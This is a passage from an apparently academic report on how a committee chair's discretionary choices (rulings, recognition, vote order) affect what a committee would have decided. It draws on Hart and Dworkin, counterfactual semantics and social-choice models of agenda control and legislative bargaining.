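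A chair ruling on whether an amendment is germane is like Dworkin's sergeant who is told to pick his most experienced men. When two members have an equal claim to the floor, the chair may choose either, just as a sergeant told to take any five men may choose whichever he likes. In Dworkin's example of silent rules, a dog show judge may start with the airedales or the boxers because the rules set no order of events. Similarly, if the rulebook says nothing about members attending by telephone, the chair may allow or refuse it, unless the committee has a custom.

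Hart sorted the cases differently in *Discretion* (2013), a lecture he gave at Harvard in 1956 that was published only after his death. As Dajović describes it, Hart separated express discretion, which lawmakers knowingly give to an official, from tacit discretion, which arises when a rule turns out to allow more than one result. He counted applying standards such as "due care" as express discretion, along with the power to issue fishing licences. Applying "germane" would probably count too, since whoever wrote it must have known that chairs would have to interpret it. Dworkin's division is more useful to the officer, because she needs to know whether the question before the chair had a right answer.

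Hart's lecture does bear on the chair's freer choices. If a guest takes a martini instead of a sherry because he likes martinis, Hart would not call his choice discretion. Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart’s Lost Essay*, places Hart's idea of discretion midway between arbitrary choice and the application of a definite rule. The person exercising it should have a reason that others could accept. A chair who recognized Abbott because he enjoys Abbott's jokes would fail that test. But others could accept his recognizing Abbott because the meeting has run late, and they could also accept his recognizing Young instead because she has barely spoken all day.

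### If hard cases have right answers

Dworkin argued that even hard legal cases nearly always have a right answer. In his view, the judge's task is to find the decision that best fits and justifies the law as a whole, and he imagined a judge, Hercules, with enough time and intelligence to do it. Hart called this sort of view the Noble Dream. He called the opposite view, that judges always make the law and never find it, the Nightmare. He thought both were illusions and that judges sometimes make law and sometimes find it.

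If Dworkin was right, and if his view carries over from courts to committees, the maternity-ward amendment either was germane or was not, and premise 3 looks false for vague standards. This is more plausible the more material Hercules has to work with. Dworkin expected ties between two answers to be rare in a legal system with many statutes and precedents, and more likely in one with few. The US House has volumes of rulings on germaneness, while the grants committee has a rulebook and some old minutes, so a tie is much easier to imagine in the committee.

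Dworkin's view doesn't help with the two raised hands. No standard determines whom the chair should recognize once the ranking has run out, so Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, would have nothing to interpret.

A right answer would also tell the officer only how the chair should have ruled. Hart compares a court to the official scorer in a game. Once the players appoint a scorer, his record of the score is final, and a run he records by mistake still counts. But he can be wrong, because the scoring rule hasn't changed and he has a duty to apply it. Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", where the score is whatever the scorer decides, so he can't make a mistake.

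A chair ruling on germaneness applies a rule, as a scorer does, and can misapply it. If he wrongly rules the maternity-ward amendment out of order and no member appeals, the committee votes without it, and a simulation of what would have happened has to include the error. If the officer instead simulates a chair who always rules correctly, she will learn what the committee would have decided with a better chair than it had.

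### The chair as a particular person

The committee's chair, here called Hale, is a real person whom the officer has probably met, though the argument so far has treated the chair as an office with powers. A colleague who has sat beside him for nine years might say at once that Hale would have called on Young, because he always turns to whoever has spoken least. If she is right, Hale's character settles a choice that the rules leave open. The officer can fairly rely on his character because the members delegated that choice to their chair.

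Whether Hale's practice is a personal habit or a committee custom depends on how the other members regard it. In "Sovereign and Subject", another chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart distinguishes a group's habits from its rules. People can have a habit of going to the cinema on Saturdays without minding if a neighbour stays at home. They have a rule only if they criticise departures as faults and think the criticism justified. If the members would object when Hale passed over the quietest person, the practice is a custom and already part of the committee's procedures. Premise 2 then fails, because the choice isn't left to the chair. If they wouldn't object, the practice is only Hale's habit, and people depart from their habits when they are tired or annoyed.

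Hart's distinction also helps where the written rules are silent. When a member's telephone line goes dead during a roll call, a practice of ringing back is a custom only if members would complain when Hale didn't do it. Without a custom, it may be unclear whether he has the power to improvise. Hart thought courts sometimes settle questions about a legal system's most basic rules without prior authority, and gain it afterwards because people go along with the decision: "all that succeeds is success". The Commons stand-ins who carried out the Speaker's selection of amendments seem to have gained their authority in much the same way. To simulate the dropped call, the officer has to work out both what Hale would have done and whether the other six would have put up with it.

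### A choice that nobody made

Suppose Hale likes to hear from quiet people but also likes to finish on time, so his character doesn't favour either member. Is there still a fact about whom he would have recognized?

Alan Hájek's draft book *Most Counterfactuals are False* quotes two stories by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that illustrate the difficulty. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and somebody runs off with it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads, Tweedledum is sure it landed tails, and one of them is right. In the second, somebody steals the coin before they toss it, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker thinks that neither is right in this case, unless some further fact favours one side. If the committee had met for the extra hour and the secretary had lost the minutes, the officer would be in the same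 position as the first pair, because Hale would have recognized somebody and the officer wouldn't know whom. But the extra hour never took place, so her position is more like that of the second pair.

Counterfactuals are claims about what would have happened. Around 1970, Stalnaker and David Lewis separately developed similar accounts of when they are true. On both accounts, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the possible situations where A happens and which otherwise most resemble the actual world. They disagreed about ties, where different situations resemble the actual world equally. The standard example is whether the French composer Bizet would have been Italian if he and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots. They could both have been Italian or both French, and according to *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?*, there is no good reason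 to think that either situation is closer to the actual one.

Lewis required C to happen in all of the closest situations. For him, it is false that Bizet would have been Italian and also false that he would not have been. Stalnaker kept the principle of conditional excluded middle, which guarantees that either Bizet would have been Italian or he wouldn't have been. Ordinary speech seems to support Stalnaker's view. Someone who denies that Hale would have recognized Young sounds as if she is claiming that Hale would have passed Young over. In *Illusions of Commutativity*, Todd, Rabern and Schwarz re-examine linguistic evidence of this kind, which has recently won the principle new supporters. As Mandelkern notes in *Talking about worlds*, Lewis conceded that denying both claims about Bizet sounds like a contradiction.

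Stalnaker's principle, conditional excluded middle, conflicts with Lewis's account of "might". On Lewis's account, "Hale might have recognized Young first" means that it is not the case that he would have failed to recognize her first. Stalnaker's principle then implies that he would have recognized her first. By the same reasoning, if he might have recognized Abbott first, he would have. Both "might" claims can be true together, but it can't be true that Hale would have recognized each of them before the other, so one has to give up either Stalnaker's principle or Lewis's account.

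Stalnaker's principle also helps the officer less than it seems to. Todd and colleagues state it strongly, as implying a fact about how every unflipped coin would have landed. But Stalnaker himself says of the stolen coin that neither brother is right. He can accept that Hale would have recognized Young or would not have, without accepting that there is a fact about which is true.

Some philosophers believe that primitive facts, which rest on nothing more basic, make counterfactuals true. Hájek describes and rejects this view in *Contra counterfactism*, and traces it to the Molinists, followers of a sixteenth-century Jesuit who held that God knows what every free person would do in every possible situation. If the view were right, premise 3 would be false. But the officer would still have no evidence to find, because such a fact wouldn't rest on Hale's character or anything else the officer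 could investigate.

Hájek, at the opposite extreme, thinks both brothers are wrong about the stolen coin and would still be wrong if it were heavily biased. Suppose a coin has a 99.9999 per cent chance of landing heads, and that this is enough to make it true that the coin would land heads. Then the same is true of each of 100 million tosses, so all 100 million would land heads. But the chance of that is less than one in 10^43. Hájek concludes that a high chance of an outcome is never enough to make it true that the outcome would happen. Since quantum physics gives almost every expected outcome some tiny chance of not happening, he thinks it is false even that he would come down if he jumped.

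Hájek says many listeners think he has lost his "philosophical marbles" for holding that most ordinary counterfactuals are false. The officer can stay out of that dispute, because he accepts that people may properly assert most of them anyway. She may still say that a motion with two supporters out of seven would have failed. His standard gives her no special reason to doubt claims about how a chair would have ruled.

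The step about adding up the tosses should worry her more. Suppose Hale makes twenty independent choices in the extra hour, with a 95 per cent chance of taking the more likely option each time. The chance that he does so all twenty times is about 36 per cent. A program that always picks his most likely choice will produce the same meeting on every run, but the real meeting would probably have differed from it somewhere.

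Unlike a coin toss, Hale's ruling may be fully determined by his character and the exact circumstances, but "if the committee had deliberated for another hour" doesn't specify those circumstances. *unspecific antecedents* discusses the example "if Bob had wine, his medication would cause a severe reaction", which seems to commit the speaker to the same claim about red wine in particular. Hájek uses this pattern to support his scepticism. Likewise, someone who claims that Hale would have recognized Young seems committed to that claim both for an hour late that evening, when he wanted to go home, and for an hour the next morning, when he was fresh. If he would have recognized Abbott in either hour, the general claim fails. The officer can specify which hour she means, but each detail she adds is her choice, not the committee's.

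### What holds on every path

The officer may still reach some firm conclusions without deciding whom Hale would have recognized. Supervaluation counts a claim as true if it holds on every admissible way of settling the open points, false if it fails on all of them, and unsettled if it holds on only some. Bas van Fraassen developed the method in the 1960s, and Stalnaker applied it to ties like the one about Bizet.

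Vague words like "heap" illustrate this. If a pile of sand is a borderline case, "this is a heap" is unsettled, because one could reasonably draw the line on either side of the pile. But one may still want to count "this is either a heap or a non-heap" as true, as Dorr discusses in *Supervaluationism* (2005), and it comes out true wherever one draws the line. Philosophers usually add that the unsettled claims are neither true nor false. *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) argues that the method can serve its main purpose without this addition, so the officer needn't take a view on it.

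Suppose, as before, that four of the seven members would vote to pay the clinic in full and five would vote to refer the question. A special rule lets members move to close debate, and five would vote for the motion if Abbott made it. If Hale recognizes Abbott first, the committee closes debate and pays the clinic. If he recognizes Young first, the committee refers the question and the clinic waits. So the claim that the clinic would have been paid on Friday is unsettled. But it is true that the committee would have either paid in full or referred the question, and would not have refused payment outright, so the officer knows not to write to the clinic that its grant is over.

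If the case is changed so that only four members would support closing debate, Abbott's motion fails because it needs five votes. Debate continues, Young gets the floor before the hour is up, and the committee refers the question. If Hale recognizes Young first, the committee refers it sooner. Hale's choice is still open, but both options lead to the same decision. Premise 1 is therefore false as it stands, because procedures can settle what a committee would decide without settling how it would get there. Showing that the committee's answer is open requires showing that the chair's open choices would change the decision, which depends partly on the votes.

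Which claims hold also depends on which choices count as admissible. If the officer admits every choice that the written rules allow, she must include a meeting in which Hale uses every opening to favour Abbott, and few interesting claims will hold across all the meetings. If she admits only what Hale would do in character, more claims will hold, but the limits of his character are vague. Supervaluation also ignores how likely each path is. A claim that holds on ninety-nine paths and fails on one very unlikely path still counts as unsettled, which is a reason to report a range of results with their chances instead.

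Even so, the officer can now judge premise 3 for each kind of gap. For a vague standard such as "germane", the premise is false in clear cases, because any competent chair would rule the same way. In unclear cases, the standard doesn't predict the ruling, even if Dworkin is right that it has a correct application, so the officer has to rely on what she knows of Hale. She also has to do this when the rules delegate a choice to the chair. Premise 3 is false there if Hale's character clearly favours one option, but it stands if he is evenly balanced between them. Where the written rules are silent, a custom that covers the case leaves the chair no choice, so premise 2 is false. Without a custom, the case is like a delegated choice, except that members might not accept what the chair did.

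### When the chair retires

Much of this depends on Hale being in the chair, which is a safe assumption if the committee deliberates for only an extra hour. But people who propose to act on the results of hypothetical deliberation often have much longer periods in mind. The officer might reasonably ask what policy on takeovers the committee would have reached after ten years of dealing with them, and Hale would probably have retired by then.

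Hart's chapter on sovereignty describes an absolute monarch, Rex, whose subjects have obeyed him long enough to form a habit. When Rex dies, his son, Rex II, begins to issue orders. The subjects' habit of obeying Rex doesn't give his son a right to obedience, or even make it likely that they will obey him. Hart argues that power passes smoothly only if people already accept a rule of succession, for example that the eldest son inherits. Such a rule can apply to future rulers nobody has met, which a habit of obeying one man cannot do.

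The foundation's bylaws presumably contain such a rule, perhaps that the committee elects a chair from among its members every three years. The rule ensures that Hale's successor will have his powers, but not that she will share his fondness for quiet members. The colleague who could predict Hale after nine years at his side would know much less about how Mills or Young would behave as chair.

The officer would also have to work out who would succeed Hale. Hale would preside over the election, where he might have to choose whom to recognize for nominations and rule on whether a late nomination was in order. This is awkward if the chair's character is supposed to settle the choices that the rules leave open, because similar choices help determine who the next chair is. The chain starts with Hale, whom the officer knows, so it isn't an infinite regress. But each election can split the simulation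 into several versions, and after a few elections the chair may be someone who joined the committee during the simulation, whose character the officer would have to make up.

She could avoid all this by keeping Hale in the chair for the full ten years, but that would change the procedures. The bylaws give the chair's powers to whoever holds the office, just as Hart's rule of succession gives authority to whoever is next in line.

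A longer simulation might make some rulings easier to predict. Hart points out that when an official decides an unforeseen case, the decision makes the rule's aim more definite. If later chairs follow earlier rulings, "germane" will have fewer unclear cases after ten years than it has now. But its settled meaning may depend on who ruled first. Hale's successors may routinely accept conditions on hospitals if he admits the maternity-ward amendment, or reject them if he rules it out, and members who join later may not know that the question was once open.

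## Formal models of how a chair's choices change the result

The grants officer can ignore any choice by the chair that would have changed only how the committee reached its decision. To identify these choices, she has to work out how members would vote in each case. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1940s, mostly with models in which members have fixed rankings of the options and vote on two at a time.

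A case invented for this report illustrates most of their results. Suppose the clinic question has reached the finance subcommittee, which has five voting members and a chair who by custom doesn't vote on grants. The subcommittee can pay the clinic in full, pay half or pay nothing. Two members rank the options in that order. Another two think the hospital should carry part of the cost, so they prefer half, then nothing, then full payment. The fifth member, Fenn, would rather pay nothing now that the hospital owns the clinic. But she thinks half a payment would keep the clinic open without enough nurses, so she ranks full payment second and half last.

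Paying in full beats paying half by 3–2, because Fenn sides with the first pair. Paying half beats paying nothing by 4–1, and paying nothing beats paying in full by 3–2. The subcommittee therefore has a majority cycle, in which each option loses to another even though each member's own ranking is consistent. This means there is no Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others.

### Choosing the order of votes

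Suppose the chair picks two of the three options for the subcommittee to vote on first, and the winner then faces the third in a second vote. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, call this the amendment procedure and list the British Parliament and the US Congress among its users. If members vote sincerely, meaning they support whichever of the two options they prefer, the chair can make any option in the cycle win by holding it back until the last vote.

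Members who look ahead vote differently. If the first vote is between full payment and half payment, they can see that full payment would lose the second vote to no payment, while half payment would win it. They are in effect choosing between no payment and half payment, and four of the five prefer half. The two members who most want full payment vote against it in the first round, because supporting it would leave the clinic with nothing.

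| First vote | Added last | Result if members vote sincerely | Result if members look ahead | Result either way if Fenn prefers full, then nothing, then half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full v half | Nothing | Nothing | Half | Full |
| Half v nothing | Full | Full | Nothing | Full |
| Full v nothing | Half | Half | Full | Full |

With Fenn's original ranking, the chair's order decides the result whether or not members look ahead, but the same order gives a different result in each case. A chair who wants the clinic to get half should hold back the "half" option if members vote sincerely and the "nothing" option if they look ahead. So the officer has to model the members' foresight as well as the chair's choice. The evidence on real legislatures is mixed. Bredereck and colleagues cite research that found strategic voting in the US Congress, and a study of the Norwegian parliament that found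 successful insincere voting was very rare. Laboratory experiments have also tested whether people vote strategically.

If members vote sincerely, the officer may not need to know how much the chair knew about their views. Curello and Sinander (2020), in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, study a committee that ranks all the options by voting on one pair at a time, with the chair choosing each pair. They prove that a chair who knows nothing about the members' preferences can do as well as one who knows them perfectly. For example, he can start with the two options he likes least, put the winner against the one he likes next least, and continue up to his favourite. He then repeats this for second place and each place below it. A simulated chair who wanted full payment could use this method and hold that option back until the end, whatever he believed about Fenn.

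The proof assumes that members' votes on a pair don't depend on what happened earlier. If the subcommittee's members look ahead, a chair who holds back full payment gets nothing for the clinic. Curello and Sinander defend sincere voting partly by arguing that, in their ranking procedure, no other way of voting is clearly better against everything the chair and the other members might do.

Under Robert's Rules, the chair wouldn't have this choice of order. Paying nothing is what happens if no motion passes, so it always comes last. If one member moves full payment and another moves to amend it to half, the subcommittee votes on the amendment and then on the motion as amended. If the two members speak in the opposite order, the first vote is still between full and half payment. The first row of the table therefore applies, and the result is nothing if members vote sincerely and half if they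 look ahead.

Even then, the chair might affect the result. If the committee has just voted to pay nothing rather than the full amount, a member could move to pay half, and four of the five would support it. The motion may depend on the chair recognizing her before the meeting ends.

### When the order makes no difference

Suppose Fenn swaps her top two options, so that she prefers full payment, then nothing, then half. Full payment now beats each of the other options by 3–2. It is a Condorcet winner, and it wins under every order of votes, as the last column of the table shows. The chair cannot change the result by choosing the order, so the officer can leave that choice out of her simulation.

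By excluding an option, the chair can change a result that he couldn't change by reordering the votes. Suppose the committee's referral mentioned "a reduced payment", and the chair rules that a proposal to pay in full is not germane. The members are left with half and nothing, and they choose half by 4–1. The clinic gets half of what it would have received without the ruling. A Commons-style power to select amendments would let the chair exclude the proposal without giving a reason.

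The economist Duncan Black found that single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner when the number of members is odd. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line, such as the size of a payment, and each member has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The median member's favourite then beats every other option in a two-way vote.

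If Fenn ranked no payment first, half second and full payment last, the subcommittee would meet Black's condition. Two of the other members rank full payment first and two rank half first, so the median favourite would be half, which would beat full payment 3–2 and no payment 4–1. But a committee can have a Condorcet winner without meeting the condition. If Fenn instead ranks full payment first, no payment second and half last, each option is some member's last choice, so no ordering of the options along a line makes everyone's preferences single-peaked. Full payment is still the Condorcet winner.

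A Condorcet winner can lose under the successive procedure, which many continental European parliaments use. Members accept or reject one option at a time. In the model of Bredereck and colleagues, a sincere member votes for an option only if she prefers it to every option still to come. In the case where half payment is the Condorcet winner, if the chair puts it to the vote first, only the two members who rank it top support it, so it fails. The choice is then between full payment and no payment, and no payment wins 3–2. Under this procedure, a Condorcet winner is guaranteed to win only if it is one of the last two options put to the vote.

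### How often the chair can find a suitable order

Bredereck and colleagues state that, under the amendment procedure, a chair can make an option win if and only if it belongs to the top cycle, the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside the group. They assume sincere votes, complete rankings and an odd number of members. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only option in the top cycle. In the subcommittee's majority cycle, all three options belong to it. Even with many options, a computer can quickly check whether the chair can make a given option win and find a voting order that does so.

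They then applied their methods to 135 sets of real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. For each set, they counted how many options, apart from the one that would have won anyway, could win under some order. The average share under the amendment procedure was zero to three decimal places with three or four options, and 3.5 per cent with five or more. The successive procedure was easier to control, with averages of 15.7 per cent for three or four options and 8.1 per cent for five or more.

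These figures suggest that the subcommittee's cycle is unusual and that the officer will often find a Condorcet winner if she knows how the members rank a few fixed options. But the library isn't a sample of committees. Its sets have between 5 and 14,081 voters, who ranked options that somebody else had listed, whereas committee members can add options by proposing amendments.

Cycles are much harder to avoid when members can propose anything. Suppose the subcommittee can set both the size of the payment and the number of months it covers. Each possible grant is a point on a two-dimensional map, and each member prefers points closer to her own ideal. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that if no point on such a map beats all the others, every point belongs to a single cycle. With two or more dimensions,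 a point that beats all the others exists only when the members' ideals balance around it in a very particular way. Otherwise, a chair facing sincere voters could start from any grant and reach any other through a series of majority votes.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends this result to preferences that don't depend on distance, provided that they are continuous and no two members' preferences coincide locally. The chair can then reach virtually any point, even one that every member likes less than some available alternative.

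Feld, Grofman and Miller argue that chairs would find this power hard to use. Their argument relies on the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with at least half the members' ideals on or to each side of it. The smaller the yolk, the harder the chair's task. Moving a committee towards the centre of the members' views is also much easier than moving it away, so they expect plausible sequences of votes to end near the centre. If a simulation ended with a ten-year grant that nobody wanted, the result would deserve suspicion, even though McKelvey's theorem allows it.

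### A chair who chooses each proposal as the meeting goes on

McKelvey's chair relies on members not anticipating later votes. Later theorists found that far-sighted members limit a chair who has to announce the whole sequence of votes in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a chair who can instead choose each proposal after seeing the last vote. Only the chair can make proposals, and the chair doesn't vote. The number of rounds is finite, and everyone looks ahead. In each round, the members choose between the chair's proposal and the current default, and the winner becomes the new default.

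The chair's power depends on whether the situation is "manipulable", meaning that for every option except the chair's favourite, there is another option that both the chair and a majority strictly prefer. Suppose the chair and the members all have strict preferences over a finite list of options, and the number of rounds is at least the number of options minus one. Then the chair gets his favourite from every starting point if and only if the situation is manipulable.

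The subcommittee's cycle can be tested in this way. Suppose the clinic gets nothing by default, there are two rounds, and the chair ranks full payment first, half second and nothing last. The situation is manipulable because he prefers half to nothing and full payment to half, and in each case a majority agrees with him.

The chair starts by proposing half. The members know that if half passes, he will propose full payment next and win 3–2. If half fails, he will propose it again in the last round, when it will beat paying nothing. The first vote therefore decides between full payment and half, and the first pair and Fenn vote for half because it leads to full payment. Fenn does so even though she likes half least. The clinic gets full payment, although a majority would have preferred to pay nothing.

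Now suppose the chair still wants full payment most but agrees with Fenn that half would be the worst outcome. The situation is no longer manipulable, because the only option that beats nothing is half, which he likes less than nothing. Members know that if they reject his first proposal, he won't offer half in the last round, and the clinic will get nothing. A majority prefers nothing to full payment, so they vote down any proposal that would lead to full payment. He could have got full payment by committing in advance to propose it first and half second, because rejecting full payment would then have led to half. But once members had rejected full payment, he wouldn't want to propose half.

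These two chairs have the same powers and the same favourite, but one gets full payment and the other gets nothing. To simulate a chair who pursues his own preferences, the officer would need to know the chair's whole ranking and whether members believed he would carry out an announced plan.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the situation is manipulable only if that winner is also the chair's favourite. Manipulable here means that the chair can get his way from every starting point, so a chair with a different favourite may still get his way from some of them. Suppose Fenn again prefers full payment, then nothing, then half, and the clinic gets nothing by default. A chair whose favourite is half can propose half and never offer full payment. A majority accepts half because it prefers half to nothing, and the chair has excluded full payment, the Condorcet winner, without ruling on it.

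Ali and colleagues show that richer choices are usually manipulable. When members prefer proposals close to their ideals, this is almost always true with three or more dimensions. It is also true when the committee is dividing money, and three rounds are then enough for the chair to get his favourite outcome under majority rule. But on a single dimension, the chair can't move the committee from any point between his own ideal and the median member's.

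The chair's power also depends on the deadline. In related models where members can reopen a decision indefinitely, the chair has much less power. When the officer asks what the committee would have decided with "another hour", she may be giving the simulated chair more power than he would have had in an open-ended discussion.

This model gives the chair more power than he has in any of the bodies whose rulebooks were compared above. The Speaker of the Commons can pass over an amendment but can't write one, and under Robert's Rules the chair of a small board can make motions, but so can the other members. A chair could get close to this power by recognizing only members who would propose what he wanted. He would need to know who those members were, and it would work only if no one else got the floor.

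### What an appeal can change

An appeal can return these decisions to the majority, as it does in the case where full payment is the Condorcet winner and the chair has ruled it not germane. If the ruling stands, the clinic gets half. If the members overturn it, the clinic gets full payment, which three of the five prefer. So if a member appeals and everyone votes according to the result they want, the members overturn the ruling and the chair can no longer exclude full payment.

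Members may not vote that way. A member who wants full payment might still vote to sustain the ruling if they agree that full payment falls outside the referral. The chair could also vote to sustain it, if the custom that stops him voting on grants doesn't extend to appeals. His vote would make the count 3–3, and under Robert's Rules a tie sustains the ruling, so the clinic would still get half.

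In the majority cycle, the appeal has much less effect. Suppose members vote sincerely and the chair, who wants half payment, rules out full payment. Overturning the ruling doesn't change the result if he also controls the order of votes, because he can put full payment against no payment first and then put the winner against half.

Letting members appeal the order doesn't settle the matter either, because some majority prefers another order whichever one the chair picks. If the chair's order leads to half payment, the first pair and Fenn would prefer the order that leads to full payment. If it leads to full payment, the second pair and Fenn would prefer the order that leads to nothing. If it leads to nothing, four members would prefer the order that leads to half payment. The same is true when members look ahead, since the three orders still lead to three different results.

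A rule could end this by allowing only one appeal and requiring the member who makes it to name the order she wants instead. Suppose the chair's order leads to full payment. An appeal for the order that leads to no payment would succeed by 3–2, but one for the order that leads to half payment would fail. The result would then depend on who appealed, and if two members tried to appeal at the same time, the chair would have to choose between them.

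### Whether the rules themselves are stable

The political scientist William Riker thought this problem affected institutions in general. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980), he noted that theorists had spent a generation looking for equilibria in people's tastes and had found that these were rare. Institutions can produce stable decisions, but people choose institutions too, and Riker called them "congealed tastes". Those who keep losing under a rule have a reason to change it, so the instability passes from the decisions to the rules.

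If that is right, holding the committee's procedures fixed hides some of the openness the officer was trying to remove. The five subcommittee members have no more reason to agree on a voting order than on a payment.

Shepsle had offered a more hopeful account a year earlier, in response to McKelvey. According to study notes on his *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), having members vote on one dimension at a time can make an outcome stable even though another would beat it in a straight vote. Shepsle called this a structure-induced equilibrium because the stability comes from the rules and not from the members' preferences alone.

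For example, suppose the same five members must also decide whether to pay a school in full or in half, and that paying the clinic nothing is no longer an option. The first pair and Fenn still want to pay the clinic in full, and the second pair and Fenn want to pay the school in full. If the subcommittee votes on the two grants separately, both pass in full, each by 3–2, and nobody can change either result alone.

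Suppose, though, that the first pair care more about holding down the school's grant than the clinic's, and the second pair the reverse. Both pairs would rather pay half of each grant than pay both in full. That package would win by 4–1 if a member could propose it. It wouldn't be stable either, because three members would then vote to restore the clinic's full grant and a different three would vote to restore the school's, so the subcommittee would again be paying both in full.

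The germaneness rule prevents this by barring members from attaching the school's grant to a motion about the clinic. But the chair has to apply the rule. If he describes the motion's subject as this clinic's grant, the package is out of order and both payments pass in full. If he describes it as the year's remaining spending, the package comes to a vote and the equilibrium no longer holds. Shepsle's account therefore gives the officer a stable answer only if she knows how the chair would rule.

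Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, considered what the wider worry that "anything can happen" under majority rule meant for the study of politics. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, discussed a more direct response to Riker, the view that the rules are themselves part of a larger equilibrium of people's behaviour. A member who loses today because of the chair's order may still support the rule that lets the chair choose it, because arguing about the order at every meeting would leave her worse off.

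That is a plausible description of most committees, and it gives the officer some reason to hold the rules fixed for an hour. The reason is weaker over ten years, because members have time to notice who keeps losing. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, add that people also break and "interpret" rules, and ask whether this makes rules too unstable a basis for studying institutions. In a committee, the chair does much of that interpreting.

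### How much recognition is worth

In most committees, the chair has more control over who gets the floor than over the order of votes. Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, modelled what a member gains by getting the floor. An odd number of members divide a sum of money by majority vote, and each cares only about her own share. One member, chosen at random, proposes a division. Under a closed rule, nobody can amend her proposal. If a majority accepts it, the meeting ends. If not, a proposer is again chosen at random, and members value money received one round later at a fraction δ of its worth now.

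Suppose five members are dividing the foundation's leftover budget and don't mind waiting, so δ is 1. Before anyone is recognized, each expects 20 per cent on average. If a proposal fails, they return to that position, so a member will accept an offer of 20 per cent. The recognized member needs two votes besides her own, so she offers 20 per cent each to two colleagues, gives the other two nothing, and keeps 60 per cent.

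With n members and a discount factor of δ, the proposer keeps a share of 1 − δ(n−1)/(2n) of the leftover budget. She keeps more when members are less patient (when δ is lower), because waiting is worth less to the people whose votes she needs. With five members and a δ of 0.9, she keeps 64 per cent.

Being recognized first therefore triples a member's expected share, from 20 to 60 per cent, and reduces each other member's from 20 to 10 per cent. The model chooses this member at random. But if a chair chooses, and nobody knows his habits, he decides which member gets the 60 per cent.

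A chair whose habits are known can give the first proposer a large advantage. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work by Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019), who found that a modest amount of predictability about future bargaining power lets the first proposer take everything. Suppose the chair of a five-member committee always recognizes members in alphabetical order. Everyone knows who will propose next, and that she would take the whole sum if she got the chance. The other three members have nothing to gain by waiting, so the first proposer can win two of their votes by offering them almost nothing. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) finds a similar result in another model, where members may learn the order of recognition in advance. In equilibrium, the proposer gets at least half and at least one other party gets nothing.

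Giving a simulated chair a simple, fixed rule may not make him harmless. If the simulated members know the rule and bargain with it in mind, the member whose name comes first alphabetically may get the whole budget instead of 60 per cent of it.

The 60 per cent figure also assumes that members ignore the past and act the same way whenever they face the same situation. Without that assumption, any division among five members can be an equilibrium if δ is above 0.875 and below 1, according to class notes on the article, *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016). This is because members can punish anyone who proposes something else. So even a complete account of the rules, the members' aims and the order of recognition may not be enough to determine the result. The officer would also need to know what the members expected of each other.

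Most committees allow amendments, which makes recognition less valuable. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, study a version in which the procedure picks a second member after each proposal, who can either send it to a vote or replace it with a new one. The first proposer must offer enough to discourage amendments without knowing who will get the chance to make one. In their model, with five very patient members, she keeps about 41 per cent and offers about 29 per cent to each of two colleagues. Half the time, the procedure picks one of the other two members, who proposes a new division, so the first proposer's expected share is about 29 per cent, roughly half of what she would get under the closed rule.

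Amendments matter more in larger bodies. Britz and Gersbach find that in a body of 51 very patient members, only 7 of the other 50 would send a member's proposal to a vote, rather than amend it, if they got the floor. Baron and Ferejohn had predicted 25, because they assumed that anyone willing to vote for a proposal would also send it to a vote. But a member who would rather amend a proposal may still vote for it once someone else has sent it to a vote. The expected delay is about six rounds instead of one, so in a simulation of such a body, the chair would have to choose who gets the floor many more times before anything passed.

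### Arguments and doubtful rulings

None of these models includes persuasion. Members keep the rankings they arrive with, so a speech matters only if it contains a proposal. But Fenn's ranking determines whether the subcommittee has a cycle. If she ranks no payment first, full payment second and half payment last, the chair can choose the result through the order of votes. If a colleague persuades her that full payment is best, it wins under every order. If someone convinces her that half payment would be enough for the nurses, and she ranks it second and full payment last, half payment wins under every order in the amendment procedure.

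So the chair may influence the result more by choosing who speaks than by setting the order of votes. A member who has no proposal but knows what the clinic pays its nurses could decide the matter if the chair recognizes her before Fenn makes up her mind. Baron and Ferejohn's formula would assign no value to recognizing that member.

Ingham (2013) finds neither good theoretical reason nor solid evidence for the hope, held by some theorists of democracy, that deliberation makes cycles less likely. Such an effect would help the officer, since she is simulating a longer discussion.

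The models also leave out doubt about the rules, since every option in them is either available or not. The officer can work out the votes with and without a proposal that the rules may not allow. But if the results differ, as they do when full payment is the Condorcet winner, she can't use the models to predict the ruling, though she could assign a probability to each possible ruling.

In the models of agenda control, the chair knows which result he wants and uses all his powers to get it. Hale may care more about finishing on time. But even a chair with no preference would have to choose which two of the subcommittee's three options to put to the vote first, and in the cycle that choice would determine the result.

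## Laboratory experiments on agendas and speaking order

The grants officer could work out the effect of each voting order because she knew how Fenn and her colleagues ranked the three payments. In a real committee, she would have to guess the members' rankings. Experimenters avoid this problem by paying volunteers according to what their group decides. If a volunteer gets $10 when the group chooses full payment, $6 for half and $2 for nothing, she probably ranks them in that order. The experimenter can then give several groups the same rankings, change only the procedure, and see whether the decisions change.

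Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) studied vote trading in committees where one member sets the order of proposals. They chose a laboratory experiment over legislative records because legislators' true preferences are hard to identify and legislators may vote to build a reputation, whereas anonymous volunteers have no reputation to build.

### The flying club

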